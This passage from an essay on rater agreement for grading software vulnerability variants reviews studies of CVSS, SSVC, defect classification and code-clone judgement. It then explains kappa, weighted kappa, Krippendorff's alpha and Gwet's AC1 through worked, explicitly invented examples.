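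Dong and colleagues used such scores to compare InfraScope's descriptions of the eight seeds with the human ones. The scores ran from 0.81 to 0.95, which they took as evidence that software and people understood the flaws in much the same way. But a score of 0.81 is hard to interpret without knowing how descriptions of two different flaws would score. They also compared the introductory pages of seven different programs for training models, and the median score was 0.88. Three of the eight seeds scored lower than that, even though both texts described the same vulnerability. The two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable because the texts are of different kinds, but they do show that two texts can score highly just because they concern the same subject. Two reports of use-after-free flaws in PDFium might therefore score highly whether or not the flaws share a pattern.

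The paper also compares InfraScope's output with human labels and descriptions. InfraScope assigns each part of a program to one of twelve broad roles, such as training or serving models, and to a narrower role within it. Averaged over 20 repositories, its broad labels matched the human ones 67.31% of the time and its narrow labels 51.63%. Its written descriptions had an average similarity of about 0.77 to the human descriptions. For LlamaIndex, a toolkit that connects language models to data, the descriptions were as similar as the average, but only 14% of the broad labels matched, so the similarity score did not show that the software and people had divided up the program quite differently.

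The match rates are probably too high, because two authors produced the human labels by correcting the software's labels. People tend to keep a suggested answer when they are unsure, so some of the matches may reflect acceptance more than independent agreement. The rates also measure agreement about what code does, not about how closely two flaws resemble each other. Still, the match rate between the same software and the same people differed by 16 percentage points depending on how finely they divided the roles. Agreement should vary similarly in a study that lets raters choose between broad and narrow root-cause classes.

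Dong and colleagues also score how alike two whole repositories are, to decide where to search. The score is the average of five equally weighted components, including the programs' purposes, their intended users and the software they depend on. Level 4 treats all other codebases alike, so it does not distinguish a pair that do much the same job, such as LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift, from a pair that do not, such as a photo viewer and a mail reader. The score could add that detail. A score to two decimal places would look more exact than the four levels, but it would depend on equal weights that nobody has tested, and different weights could reorder the repositories.

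Embeddings may be more useful for gathering candidates than for grading them. Wu and colleagues had a small language model summarise 1.06 million kernel patches as rules, then used embeddings to group similar rules. The 200 largest groups covered about 17,000 patches. People reviewed these groups, discarded those that didn't describe a real mistake and merged those that described the same one, which left 34 rules. Of these, 18 were already among the 119 that the researchers had written by hand, so the software had found many of the same patterns as the experts. The paper doesn't report how many groups were merged and how many were discarded, so it gives no error rate for the grouping.

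## Experiments on how far experts agree

None of the three collections includes a measure of agreement between the people who labelled it. We therefore look at experiments on related judgements, such as how severe a vulnerability is, what type of mistake caused a defect, and whether one piece of code is a clone of another. These judgements overlap with comparing a known vulnerability and its variant, but they are not the same. The reasons people gave for disagreeing are often more useful than the agreement figures.

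### Severity

Under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an evaluator rates a vulnerability on eight metrics, and a formula converts the ratings into a severity score from 0 to 10 and a label from "None" to "Critical". *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, by Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, tested 196 active CVSS users, who had used the system for 6.5 years on average. Each participant scored four of the study's eight vulnerabilities from short written descriptions.

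They concentrated on three metrics that experienced evaluators had told them cause arguments, so the results describe CVSS where it is weakest.

Attack Vector records how close an attacker has to be: anywhere on the network, on an adjacent network, on the computer itself, or physically present. Two of the vulnerabilities, one in Adobe Acrobat and one in Chrome, were very similar. In both, a malformed image inside a PDF makes the program write outside its reserved memory. For Chrome, about 70% of participants chose "network", the official answer, and 30% chose "local". For Acrobat, about 60% chose "local", the official answer, and 40% chose "network". The choice is difficult because the file usually arrives over the network but does its damage only when a program on the computer opens it. One official document calls the Acrobat flaw local but also recommends "network" if the victim could load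 the file either locally or over the network, so participants could find support in the guidance for both answers.

User Interaction records whether anyone other than the attacker has to do something. The test cases were two forms of cross-site scripting, an attack in which a website delivers the attacker's script to a visitor's browser. In the reflected form, the victim has to click a prepared link, and 76% of participants said the attack required interaction. In the stored form, the script is already on the website and runs for everyone who opens the page, and only 58% said this required interaction. The documentation counts visiting the page as interaction, but many participants evidently didn't know this rule.

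Scope records whether an attack affects anything beyond the security boundary of the vulnerable component. It failed in a different way, because participants' answers hardly depended on the vulnerability. For all five vulnerabilities on which the researchers tested it, around 60% of participants chose "unchanged" and 40% "changed", although the official answer was "changed" for two and "unchanged" for three. One participant wrote that asking ten people for their opinion produces "10 coin tosses", and two people drawn at random from a 60/40 split would agree 52% of the time.

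All three problems could affect the grading of pairs. FreeBSD's copy of the Kerberos code resembles the Acrobat case, because a rater can find a rule to support either answer. Raters could overlook the rule that a renamed function still counts as the same function, like the rule on visiting a page. "Same root-cause class" could cause the same problem as Scope if raters don't understand what a class is. A study could detect this by checking whether the share of yes answers changes from pair to pair.

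The percentages don't carry over to grading variants, because CVSS evaluators judge the consequences of one flaw rather than how closely the causes of two flaws match. The participants also worked from a paragraph of text. Raters with source code could settle some facts that a paragraph leaves open, but they would also have more to misread.

Two of the eight items weren't vulnerabilities in the strict sense. One was a missing safety setting on a website's cookies, and the other was a server that reveals which version of its software it runs. Neither does any damage by itself, and CVSS reserves the severity "None" for flaws that do no damage, yet fewer than 10% of participants scored either one as "None". One participant explained picking an attack vector arbitrarily to force the low score that seemed right. A rater who has already decided that a pair "feels like level 2" could likewise choose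 answers to the rubric's questions that produce that level.

### Urgency

CERT/CC's *Evaluation of the Draft Trees* reports a pilot of the first version of SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization), a method for deciding how soon to deal with a vulnerability. The analyst answers a few questions in order, following a decision tree to a recommended action. SSVC is closer in form to the rubric than CVSS is.

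Six analysts each assessed nine vulnerabilities twice, once as the software's supplier and once as an organisation that uses it. For each vulnerability they all received the same information sheet. CERT/CC had noticed in earlier trials that people who disagreed about a result often disagreed about the facts of the case, and the sheet removed that source of disagreement.

The pilot measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which works for several raters and corrects for agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

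| Question | Possible answers | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation: is anyone already using the flaw? | 3 | 0.807 |
| Technical impact: does the attacker gain partial or total control? | 2 | 0.679 |
| Exposure: how easily can attackers reach the system? | 3 | 0.480 |
| Portfolio value: how much does the component matter among the supplier's products? | 2 | 0.257 |
| Mission impact: how badly would an attack disrupt the organisation's work? | 5 | 0.146 |
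| Safety impact: how badly could people be harmed? | 5 | 0.122 |

CERT/CC warns that these values are reliably comparable only between questions with the same number of possible answers. Technical impact and portfolio value each have two. CERT/CC defined portfolio value as "some combination" of the software's importance, the number of installations and how many people rely on each, and left analysts to decide how to weigh the three. It later dropped the portfolio value question. The four-level ladder also combines considerations, location and cause, but its rubric fixes the order in which raters consider them.

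The value for exploitation may be high simply because each information sheet had an entry on the state of exploitation. For a flaw in a program for managing websites, the entry begins "Appears to be active exploitation of this vulnerability". An analyst who then chooses "active" from three options is mostly repeating what the sheet said. The same thing could happen with pairs. If the organisers tell raters which function each missing check belongs in, the raters will agree nearly perfectly on "same function", but their agreement won't show whether they could have worked it out from the code.

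For the final result, CERT/CC treated an analyst's whole route through the tree as one label, so two analysts who differed on one of four questions counted as disagreeing just as much as two who differed on all four. Kappa on this measure was 0.226 for suppliers and 0.295 for users. The four-level scale, by contrast, can miss disagreement. With LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift, for example, raters could disagree about the pattern and still both give level 4.

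Five of the six analysts had written the system they were testing. The sixth exposed two places where the other five had relied on an understanding they had never written down. CERT/CC accepts that their shared background probably raised agreement somewhat. The analysts also met to discuss their differences, and could amend their answers, before CERT/CC calculated the coefficients. CERT/CC doesn't say whether it used the original or the amended answers. If it used the amended ones, the coefficients partly measure how persuasive the analysts were. CERT/CC then made about ten changes to the system but didn't repeat the test, so there is no evidence that the changes improved agreement.

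### Types of mistake

Severity and urgency concern what a flaw can do, but someone grading variants has to judge what caused it. The closest experiment on causes is older and deals with ordinary programming defects. *The Repeatability of Code Defect Classifications* (El Emam and Wieczorek, 1998) used inspection records from a German company developing a data analysis program. Two people inspected each piece of code. Each worked alone with a checklist, looking for defects and assigning every one to a type, such as "Checking", "Memory" or "Interface", before they compared findings.

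Three inspectors worked in two pairs. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement two raters would reach by chance. Kappa was 0.66 for the 99 defects that both members of the first pair had found, and 0.82 for 41 such defects in the second. By the conventions that El Emam and Wieczorek cite, the first value is good and the second is excellent.

The conditions favoured agreement, however. One inspector in each pairing had written the code. The comparison also left out every defect that only one of them had noticed, which was more than three quarters of the total. Defects that two people notice independently may well be easier to classify. About two thirds of the 41 were documentation defects, such as a function without a proper description, which are unlikely to be confused with other types, such as memory leaks. El Emam and Wieczorek simulated how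 the inspectors would have classified the defects they missed, and kappa almost never fell below 0.6. But the simulation assumes that people would classify the defects they missed much as they classified the ones they found.

The first pairing often disagreed over whether a defect belonged under "Assignment" or "Data", possibly because the checklist has almost the same question for both. The "Assignment" question is whether "all library variables that capture a characteristic or state of the object" have definitions, and the "Data" question is whether "any missing variables for the object definition" exist. When the researchers merged the two types, kappa for the first pairing rose from 0.66 to 0.73, while the other value stayed at 0.82.

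If raters often confused levels 2 and 3 of the four-level scale, merging them would probably improve agreement there too. But the scale would then no longer distinguish the same pattern from a merely similar type of mistake, which is the distinction most readers would want. El Emam and Wieczorek also suggest defining the two types more clearly, which is a better remedy.

This experiment was closer to grading pairs than the CVSS studies were in one respect, because the inspectors had the source code. But they classified one defect at a time, and a rater has to classify two. A rater who classifies a single flaw correctly 90% of the time would classify both flaws in a pair correctly only 81% of the time, if the errors are independent. The inspectors also chose from only eleven types, far fewer than the CWE catalogue offers. None of the experiments here asked people to assign CWE entries, so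 agreement on the rubric's first question could be much lower than 0.66 unless the organisers shorten the list.

The blog Shape of Code discusses two larger sets, of 962 and 675 defects, that raters classified by impact, such as performance or usability. Impact is an effect of a defect, so even excellent agreement on it would be little evidence that raters agree on causes.

### Clones

Judging whether two pieces of code are clones requires comparing them directly, as does grading a vulnerability against a variant. In *Subjectivity in Clone Judgment*, Kapser, Anderson and colleagues (2007) showed eight clone researchers 20 candidate clones that a detection tool had found in the PostgreSQL database program. Each researcher decided privately whether each candidate was a clone, using their own definition. At least seven of the eight agreed on half of the candidates, and at least six agreed on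 65%.

At least seven of the eight researchers agreed on about 50% of the candidates in the study by Kapser and colleagues, but it is hard to say how good this is because the paper doesn't correct for chance. If all eight had tossed coins, at least seven would have matched on only 7% of the candidates. If each had answered "clone" at random 80% of the time, at least seven would have matched on about 50%. Readers would need to know how often each researcher answered "clone" to interpret the result.

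The discussion afterwards showed that the researchers had all noticed the same features of the code but drawn opposite conclusions from them. Some took a standard programming idiom as a reason to call the code a clone, while others took it as a reason not to. Other reasons for saying no included that they wouldn't have copied and pasted the code themselves, that nobody could usefully combine the two passages, and that the code was boring. These reasons concern different things: how the code came to exist, what to do about it, and whether it is worth anyone's time. Raters given only the word "variant" could easily differ in the same way, with one grading how closely the two vulnerabilities resemble each other, another how the finder got from one to the other, and a third how dangerous the variant is.

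Experts can still disagree when they are told what the judgement is for. In *Raters' Reliability in Clone Benchmarks Construction* (2017), Charpentier, Falleri and colleagues asked raters whether each of about 600 possible clones from two Java programs was a true clone for a particular purpose. The purposes were reorganising the code and keeping copies consistent when one of them changes. Each program had four raters: one of its main developers and three outsiders with long experience of Java. The outsiders seldom agreed with each other or with the developer. The raters all co-wrote the paper, but the colleague who ran the experiment kept the research questions from them.

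Charpentier and colleagues review earlier studies of agreement between raters. Walenstein and colleagues found that agreement depended strongly on the wording of the question and on the program. Mende and colleagues gave nine raters a concrete scenario for deciding whether two functions were similar, and found reasonable agreement. However, these raters judged whole functions, which may be easier than judging fragments, and no developer of the code checked their answers.

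The raters for BigCloneBench, a large collection of clones from many programs, had a more precise rule. They used written specifications to decide whether two functions do the same job, such as sorting a list by a particular method. That should make their answers more consistent, but the label, like the clone types, doesn't show whether both functions contain a flaw.

### The same rater on another day

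Raters can also disagree with their own earlier scores. Nine months after the main survey, 59 of the participants in the CVSS study rescored two of their original vulnerabilities, mixed with two that were new to them.

| Vulnerability | Participants | Same severity | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored cross-site scripting | 32 | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| Server reveals its version | 32 | 21 | 5 | 6 |
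| Acrobat | 27 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Missing cookie setting | 27 | 12 | 8 | 7 |

The study's headline figure is that 68% of people changed at least one severity rating. Of the 118 individual ratings, 51 (43%) changed. The share of ratings is better for comparing studies, because the share of people depends on how many items each person repeats. If each person had rated ten vulnerabilities again and changed 43% of the ratings, practically everyone would have changed at least one.

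Of the changed ratings, 27 went up and 24 went down, so the participants hadn't simply become stricter or more lenient. The 43% figure might be better elsewhere, for two reasons. First, the researchers picked Acrobat and stored cross-site scripting because participants had rated them less consistently than similar items, and the other two were the items that aren't strictly vulnerabilities. Second, severity depends on eight answers, and changing one can move a score into a different band.

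In the clone experiment, Charpentier and colleagues also showed raters some of the code more than once, and the outsiders did not always give the same answer.

A study of pairs needs to check whether each rater grades consistently over time, because part of any disagreement between two people comes from each person's own inconsistency. Suppose two raters give different levels to 30% of pairs. If each also changes about 30% of their own levels when grading the same pairs a month later, the instructions are probably too vague to apply reliably. If each gives nearly the same levels again, they probably interpret the instructions differently, and a discussion would show where they differ.

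### Does expertise help?

*Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2020) compared 35 computer science students without security training, 19 students with several years of it, and 19 security professionals with a median of six years' experience. None had scored vulnerabilities with version 3 of CVSS before. After the same introductory seminar, everyone had 90 minutes to score 30 vulnerabilities from short descriptions. The researchers left out the Scope metric because CVSS's designers disagree about it. They counted an answer as wrong if it differed from that of the expert group that maintains CVSS.

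This measures accuracy against a reference, not agreement between participants.

The professionals made significantly fewer errors than the untrained students on all seven remaining metrics, and the students with security training did better than the untrained ones on most. The professionals were clearly more accurate than the trained students only on User Interaction. On that metric, the professionals' odds of an error were about a third of the untrained students', while the trained students did no better than the untrained. Allodi and colleagues suggest that practical experience helps with this metric, for example in knowing when a program will show its user a warning.

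Years of experience made less difference. Among the thirteen professionals who described their backgrounds, those with more experience tended to make fewer errors on two of the seven metrics. In the survey of 196 CVSS users, years of using CVSS had no effect on the number of correct answers. The two results are compatible because Allodi and colleagues included people who knew nothing about security, whereas everyone in the larger survey was already scoring vulnerabilities. Basic knowledge seems to matter much more than additional years of experience.

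Consulting the CVSS documentation while scoring did help in the larger survey. The participants who did best also tended to correctly answer seven questions about cases that the documentation covers. Those who rated their own knowledge of the documentation highly did no better. Over 30% of participants had never opened the documentation. When asked what the Availability metric covers, only 38% gave the official answer, and 57% wrongly included the availability of data. Even so, all the personal characteristics together explained only about 12% of the variation in performance. Wunder and colleagues conclude that most of the trouble lies in CVSS itself.

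Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. In the experiment by Allodi and colleagues, greater confidence was associated with significantly fewer errors on only two metrics. One untrained student got all seven metrics wrong for a vulnerability and reported being confident about it. A rater's stated confidence therefore cannot replace a second rater.

Holm and Afridi (2015) ran a larger study with an earlier version of CVSS. According to the summary by Wunder and colleagues, 384 participants each scored ten vulnerabilities, three of which were the same for everyone. In 38% of the evaluations, the participant's severity rating differed from the one in the US National Vulnerability Database. This figure again measures distance from a reference. Several participants in the later survey complained that the database doesn't follow the CVSS guidelines strictly.

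For grading pairs, knowledge of the particular program may matter more than general expertise. Charpentier and colleagues recommend having a program's own developers check the clones that outsiders accept. In their experiment, the developer was right by definition because the question was what would be useful to that developer. The cause of a flaw is less a matter of opinion, but a PDFium developer would still have an advantage in knowing, for example, whether SetPopup returns false because a script has destroyed the combo box. That advantage is smaller for pairs in different codebases, since few people know both programs well. Agreement might therefore fall at level 4 even if the rule for that level is clear.

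### Why the figures can't be ranked

The experiments differ in almost everything that affects a measure of agreement.

| Study | Raters | Items | Judgement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wunder and colleagues | 196 | 8, of which each person rated 4 | Three severity metrics | Finn's coefficient from 0.02 to 0.75 |
| Holm and Afridi | 384 | 10 each | Severity | 38% differed from a database |
| Allodi and colleagues | 73 | 30 | Seven severity metrics | Fewer errors with security knowledge |
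| CERT/CC | 6 | 9, in two roles | Urgency | Fleiss' kappa from 0.12 to 0.81 |
| El Emam and Wieczorek | 3, in two pairings | 99 and 41 | Type of defect | Cohen's kappa of 0.66 and 0.82 |
| Kapser and colleagues | 8 | 20 | Clone or not | At least 7 of 8 agreed on half |
| Charpentier and colleagues | 4 per program | About 600 | Clone or not, for a purpose | Outsiders seldom agreed |

This table is not enough to conclude that experts agree better about types of defect than about severity, because even two values of one coefficient, from the same people in the same survey, can mislead. Wunder and colleagues used Finn's coefficient, which counts near misses as partial agreement. Their 99 participants scored both the Acrobat flaw and a banking app that lets an attacker secretly intercept traffic between the app and the bank. The coefficient was 0.21 for Acrobat and 0.746 for the banking app, which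 Wunder and colleagues class as poor and moderate agreement, respectively. Yet two participants drawn at random would have given the same answer about 52% of the time for Acrobat and only about 45% of the time for the banking app.

The coefficient is higher for the banking app because most of the disagreement was between "network" and "adjacent network", which are one step apart on the scale. For Acrobat, it was between "network" and "local", which are two steps apart. The coefficient is more useful for judging how far apart raters tend to be, and the plain percentage is more useful when raters need to choose the same option.

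The experiments also do not show that one system works better than another. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) observes that research on inconsistent raters has typically examined a single system, such as CVSS. A fair comparison would need the same people to apply both systems to the same vulnerabilities.

### Instructions and items that went with better agreement

None of these experiments changed the instructions while keeping the raters and items the same, so they can show only which features tended to accompany good agreement.

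The contrast between technical impact and portfolio value suggests that experts agree more on questions about one identifiable fact than on questions that combine several considerations. Overlapping categories caused trouble even for people who had written the code. This is another reason to record location and cause separately in the rubric. It is also a reason to check any list of root-cause classes for entries that could both describe the same flaw.

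CVSS has written rules for most of the cases its users disagreed on, but they are spread over three documents, and only about a quarter of the participants normally used those documents while scoring. A form for rating pairs of vulnerabilities could avoid this problem by printing each rule beside the question it applies to.

A trial round also seems useful. Besides scoring vulnerabilities, the CVSS users left 311 comments on them, which two of the researchers sorted into 21 categories. The researchers first tried their definitions on 40 comments, discussed where they differed and revised the definitions, and then each sorted the full set separately. Cohen's kappa was above 0.75 for eleven categories and above 0.4 for seven more, and the other three were catch-alls for unclear remarks. The full set included the 40 comments they had already discussed, which probably raised the kappa values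 a little, so a stricter test would have used only the other 271.

Agreement depends as much on the choice of items as on the instructions. Charpentier and colleagues found that outsiders had more difficulty agreeing with the developer about true clones than about false ones, and that agreement may also depend on the program. A study of pairs could therefore report higher agreement by including many obviously unrelated pairs, much as the documentation defects probably raised agreement among the inspectors in Germany. If 80 of 100 pairs are that easy and raters agree on all of them, they can disagree on half of the remaining 20 and still reach 90% exact agreement.

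## Statistics for agreement on an ordered scale

Exact agreement is the share of pairs to which two raters give the same level. It rises when a study includes many easy pairs, and it treats a disagreement between levels 1 and 2 the same as one between levels 1 and 4. Several coefficients correct one or both of these faults. They can differ so much on the same ratings that "agreement was 0.84" means little unless the coefficient is named.

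In the invented table below, raters A and B each graded the same 50 pairs. The rows are A's levels and the columns are B's.

| | B: 1 | B: 2 | B: 3 | B: 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| A: 2 | 2 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| A: 3 | 0 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 15 |
| A: 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 10 | 16 | 15 | 9 | 50 |

### Exact agreement and kappa

The raters agree on the 8 + 10 + 9 + 7 = 34 pairs along the diagonal, so exact agreement is 34/50, or 0.68.

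Whether 0.68 is good depends on how often the raters would have agreed by chance. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* discusses a panel of doctors who judged whether caesarean sections had been appropriate. Pairs of doctors agreed on 60% to 82.5% of cases. But two doctors who each answered at random, saying "appropriate" 80% of the time, would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases.

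Jacob Cohen's kappa, from *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960), corrects for this:

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

P is exact agreement, and C is the agreement expected by chance. To find C, imagine that each rater keeps the same totals but hands out the levels at random. A puts 20% of the pairs at level 1, and so does B, so both would put a given pair there with probability 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04. The corresponding figures for levels 2, 3 and 4 are 0.30 × 0.32 = 0.096, 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 and 0.20 × 0.18 = 0.036. Together they make C = 0.262, so

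κ = (0.68 − 0.262) / (1 − 0.262) = 0.57.

The raters achieved 57% of the agreement available beyond chance, which is a kappa of 0.57. The imaginary doctors' exact agreement is also 0.68, but their kappa is 0.

### Weighted kappa

Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969), in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, recommend plain kappa when all disagreements are equally serious, and weighted kappa when one can specify how serious each is. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced the weighted version. It is easiest to write with penalties:

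weighted κ = 1 − D / E

D, the average penalty for the actual ratings, is the sum of v(i,j) × p(i,j) over all cells of the table. E, the average penalty expected by chance, is the sum of v(i,j) × a(i) × b(j) over the same cells. Here v(i,j) is the penalty when A gives level i and B gives level j, p(i,j) is the share of pairs in that cell, a(i) is the share of pairs that A puts at level i, and b(j) is the share that B puts at level j.

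The two usual sets of penalties depend on how many levels apart the ratings are. For ratings i and j on a scale with q levels, the linear penalty is |i − j| / (q − 1) and the quadratic penalty is the square of that. Dividing by q − 1 keeps the penalties between 0 and 1, but it scales D and E by the same factor, so the calculation below leaves it out.

| Levels apart | Actual pairs | Pairs expected by chance | Plain penalty | Linear penalty | Quadratic penalty |
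|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 13.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 16 | 21.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 11.9 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3.8 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

All 16 disagreements are one level apart, so the actual ratings earn 16 penalty points under every scheme. Chance ratings would earn 36.9 points under the plain scheme, 56.4 under the linear one and 103 under the quadratic one. The three kappas are therefore

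- plain: 1 − 16/36.9 = 0.57
- linear: 1 − 16/56.4 = 0.72
- quadratic: 1 − 16/103 = 0.84

The raters' performance is the same in each line. The coefficient rises because random raters would often be two or three levels apart, so the heavier penalties affect them more than the actual raters.

Warrens (2012), in *Cohen's quadratically weighted kappa is higher than linearly weighted kappa*, proved that the title's claim always holds on a scale of three or more levels if the raters disagree at least once and never by more than one level. He also cites a study in which observers graded the disability of 100 patients on six levels. Most of their disagreements were between neighbouring levels, and the linear kappa was 0.78 while the quadratic kappa was 0.91. A study of variants that uses quadratic weights could therefore report a higher kappa than one that uses linear weights, even if its raters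 agree no more closely.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Alpha also compares actual disagreement with chance disagreement, but treats the raters as interchangeable. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives the steps. The first is to enter each pair twice in a new table, once as A's level followed by B's and once in reverse. The 50 pairs supply 100 ratings, of which 20 are at level 1, 31 at level 2, 30 at level 3 and 19 at level 4.

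The second step is to find the distance between levels. For ordered levels, the distance d(c,k) is the number of ratings from level c to level k inclusive, minus half of those at the two end levels. Levels 1 and 3, for example, are (20 + 31 + 30) − (20 + 30)/2 = 56 apart. Then

α = 1 − (n − 1) × S / T

S is the sum of o(c,k) × d(c,k)² over every combination of two different levels, and T is the sum of n(c) × n(k) × d(c,k)² over the same combinations. Here n is the total number of ratings, n(c) is the number at level c, and o(c,k) is the number of pairs that received one rating of c and one of k.

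| Levels | o | d | o × d² | n(c) × n(k) × d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 25.5 | 2,601 | 403,155 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 | 30.5 | 6,511.75 | 865,132.5 |
| 3 and 4 | 5 | 24.5 | 3,001.25 | 342,142.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 56 | 0 | 1,881,600 |
| 2 and 4 | 0 | 55 | 0 | 1,781,725 |
| 1 and 4 | 0 | 80.5 | 0 | 2,462,495 |
| Sum | | | 12,114 | 7,736,250 |

Alpha is 1 − 99 × 12,114 / 7,736,250 = 0.845, and the quadratic kappa is also 0.845 to three decimal places. They are so close because both square their distances, and because the raters used the four levels often enough that the steps between them are similar in size.

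Kappa and alpha differ more when one rater is consistently stricter. Suppose raters A and B grade 50 pairs using only levels 2 and 3. Both give level 2 to 20 pairs and level 3 to 10, and they disagree on the other 20. If each gives the higher level in ten of those 20, kappa is 0.17. If B gives the higher level in all 20, kappa rises to 0.29, because the raters' totals now differ and chance agreement is lower. Alpha is 0.175 in both cases because it pools both raters' ratings. In practice, a strict rater will usually lower exact agreement as well, which reduces kappa. But for a scale that any trained expert should be able to use, it seems odd to give raters a higher agreement score because one of them applies the scale differently.

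### What the weights assume about the levels

The four levels only give an order, but linear weights make a disagreement between levels 1 and 4 count three times as much as one between neighbouring levels, and quadratic weights make it count nine times as much. Cohen's abstract describes the weights as "ratio-scaled degrees of disagreement", so a doubled weight stands for a doubled disagreement.

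Renumbering level 4 as 10, as in the earlier example about averages, lowers the linear kappa from 0.72 to 0.69 and the quadratic kappa from 0.84 to 0.75, although no rating has changed.

Ordinal alpha gives the same result whatever numbers one assigns to the levels, but the size of its steps depends on how often the raters used each level. Gwet (2015), in *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient*, objects that such weights depend on the sample and are hard to interpret. In the first table, a disagreement between levels 2 and 3 already counts about one and a half times as much as one between levels 3 and 4. If the organisers added 50 pairs that both raters put at level 4, the distance between levels 3 and 4 would triple, from 24.5 to 74.5, even though the meaning of the levels would not have changed.

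The four-level ladder has a worse problem because it mixes location and cause. The same disagreement can therefore receive a different penalty depending on the pair, and no choice of spacing can fix this. The table shows what happens when two raters differ on exactly one of the rubric's four answers.

| The raters disagree only about | Where the new flaw is | Their levels | Quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
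| Whether the pattern is the same | Same function | 1 and 3 | 4 |
| Whether the pattern is the same | Another function in the same codebase | 2 and 3 | 1 |
| Whether the pattern is the same | A different codebase | 4 and 4 | 0 |
| Whether the codebase is the same | The same function or a copy of it, same pattern | 1 and 4 | 9 |
| Whether the codebase is the same | Another function, same pattern | 2 and 4 | 4 |
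| Whether the codebase is the same | Another function, same class only | 3 and 4 | 1 |

Suppose A and B agree on the same 34 pairs as before, but the other 16 are now copied functions like FreeBSD's. The raters agree that each copy has the seed's pattern and disagree only about whether it belongs to the seed's codebase. In eight pairs A says it does and gives level 1 while B gives level 4, and in the other eight they do the reverse. Exact agreement is still 0.68 and plain kappa is 0.56, almost as before, but linear kappa falls to 0.29 and quadratic kappa to 0.03. A reader would conclude that the raters had hardly agreed, although one sentence in the rubric defining a codebase might settle all 16 cases.

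One could set a separate penalty for every combination of answers. Cohen's coefficient allows this, and the worked example by Fleiss and colleagues uses hand-picked weights that don't follow the numbering of the categories. The R package *krippendorffsalpha* also accepts user-defined distances. The penalties would be hard to justify, though, because someone would have to decide how many disagreements about a pattern are as bad as one about a codebase, and I can't think of evidence that would settle that.

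Ordinal coefficients suit the separate scales better than the ladder, especially the cause scale, whose three grades are truly ordered. The order of the location scale is less certain because of where it places copied functions. For the ladder, exact agreement and unweighted kappa make fewer assumptions than ordinal coefficients, but they also miss cases where experts disagree on the separate scales and still arrive at the same level.

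### When nearly every pair is at one level

In a second invented set of 50 pairs, raters A and B both give level 2 to 44 pairs. For three of the other six, A gives level 2 and B gives level 3. For the remaining three, A gives level 3 and B gives level 2. Exact agreement is 44/50, or 0.88.

The two raters agreed on 88% of the pairs. Each rater put 94% of the pairs at level 2 and 6% at level 3, so chance agreement is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.8872. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = −0.06, which means the raters agreed slightly less often than expected by chance.

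Weighting the disagreements doesn't change kappa here. The raters used only two neighbouring levels, so every disagreement, actual or expected, is one level apart and gets the same penalty, which cancels out of the ratio. The linear and quadratic kappas are therefore also −0.06, and ordinal alpha is −0.05.

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, considers such results a defect. In his example, two raters look for a trait in 125 people. Both find it in 118 and they disagree about the other seven, so they never agree that it is absent. They agree on 94.4% of the people, yet Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03.

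Gwet's explanation is that kappa exaggerates chance. Its formula treats every rating as if it might have been a guess, whereas a competent rater guesses only in the doubtful cases. He therefore tries to estimate how much guessing took place. If raters who guess choose between two categories with equal probability, a lot of guessing should spread the ratings evenly. Ratings concentrated in one category suggest that there was little guessing, and so little agreement by luck. His coefficient AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term:

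AC1 = (P − G) / (1 − G)

G = [π(1)(1 − π(1)) + … + π(q)(1 − π(q))] / (q − 1)

P is again exact agreement, q is the number of levels, and π(k) is the share of all ratings, from both raters together, at level k. In the second table, π is 0.94 for level 2, 0.06 for level 3 and 0 for the others. The numerator is 0.94 × 0.06 + 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.1128, and dividing by 3 gives G = 0.0376. AC1 is (0.88 − 0.0376) / (1 − 0.0376) = 0.88.

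Gwet supports his argument with a simulation in which 95% of the people have the trait and each rater guesses 5% of the time. Kappa underestimates the true reliability by 32% to 39%, depending on the number of people, while AC1 is never off by more than 1%. Xie (2013) also argues for AC1 over kappa, using ratings from two raters on two categories.

Defenders of kappa reply that it should be low in such cases. Two doctors who agree that nearly everybody is healthy, but never agree on who is ill, are not a reliable means of diagnosis. In the second table, A and B each placed three pairs at level 3 but had none in common, so their ratings give no evidence that they can tell level 2 from level 3.

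I think this reply is right about what the table shows, and it exposes a weakness in Gwet's reasoning. His simulated raters are always correct when they aren't guessing, and toss a fair coin when they are, so the simulation tests AC1 under its own assumptions. Real raters who are unsure may well choose the level they have been giving most often. Suppose two people never open the code, and each picks three of the 50 pairs at random for level 3 and gives level 2 to the rest. On average they agree on 88.7% of the pairs. That agreement gives an AC1 of 0.88, the same as for the raters in the second table.

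Kappa can also mislead in the opposite direction, though. If all 50 pairs really belong at level 2, each rater graded 47 of them correctly, yet kappa is −0.06. Kappa is also very unstable here. If the raters had agreed on one of their three level 3 pairs, it would have been 0.29, and with two it would have been 0.65. AC1 would have risen only from 0.88 to 0.92 and then 0.96.

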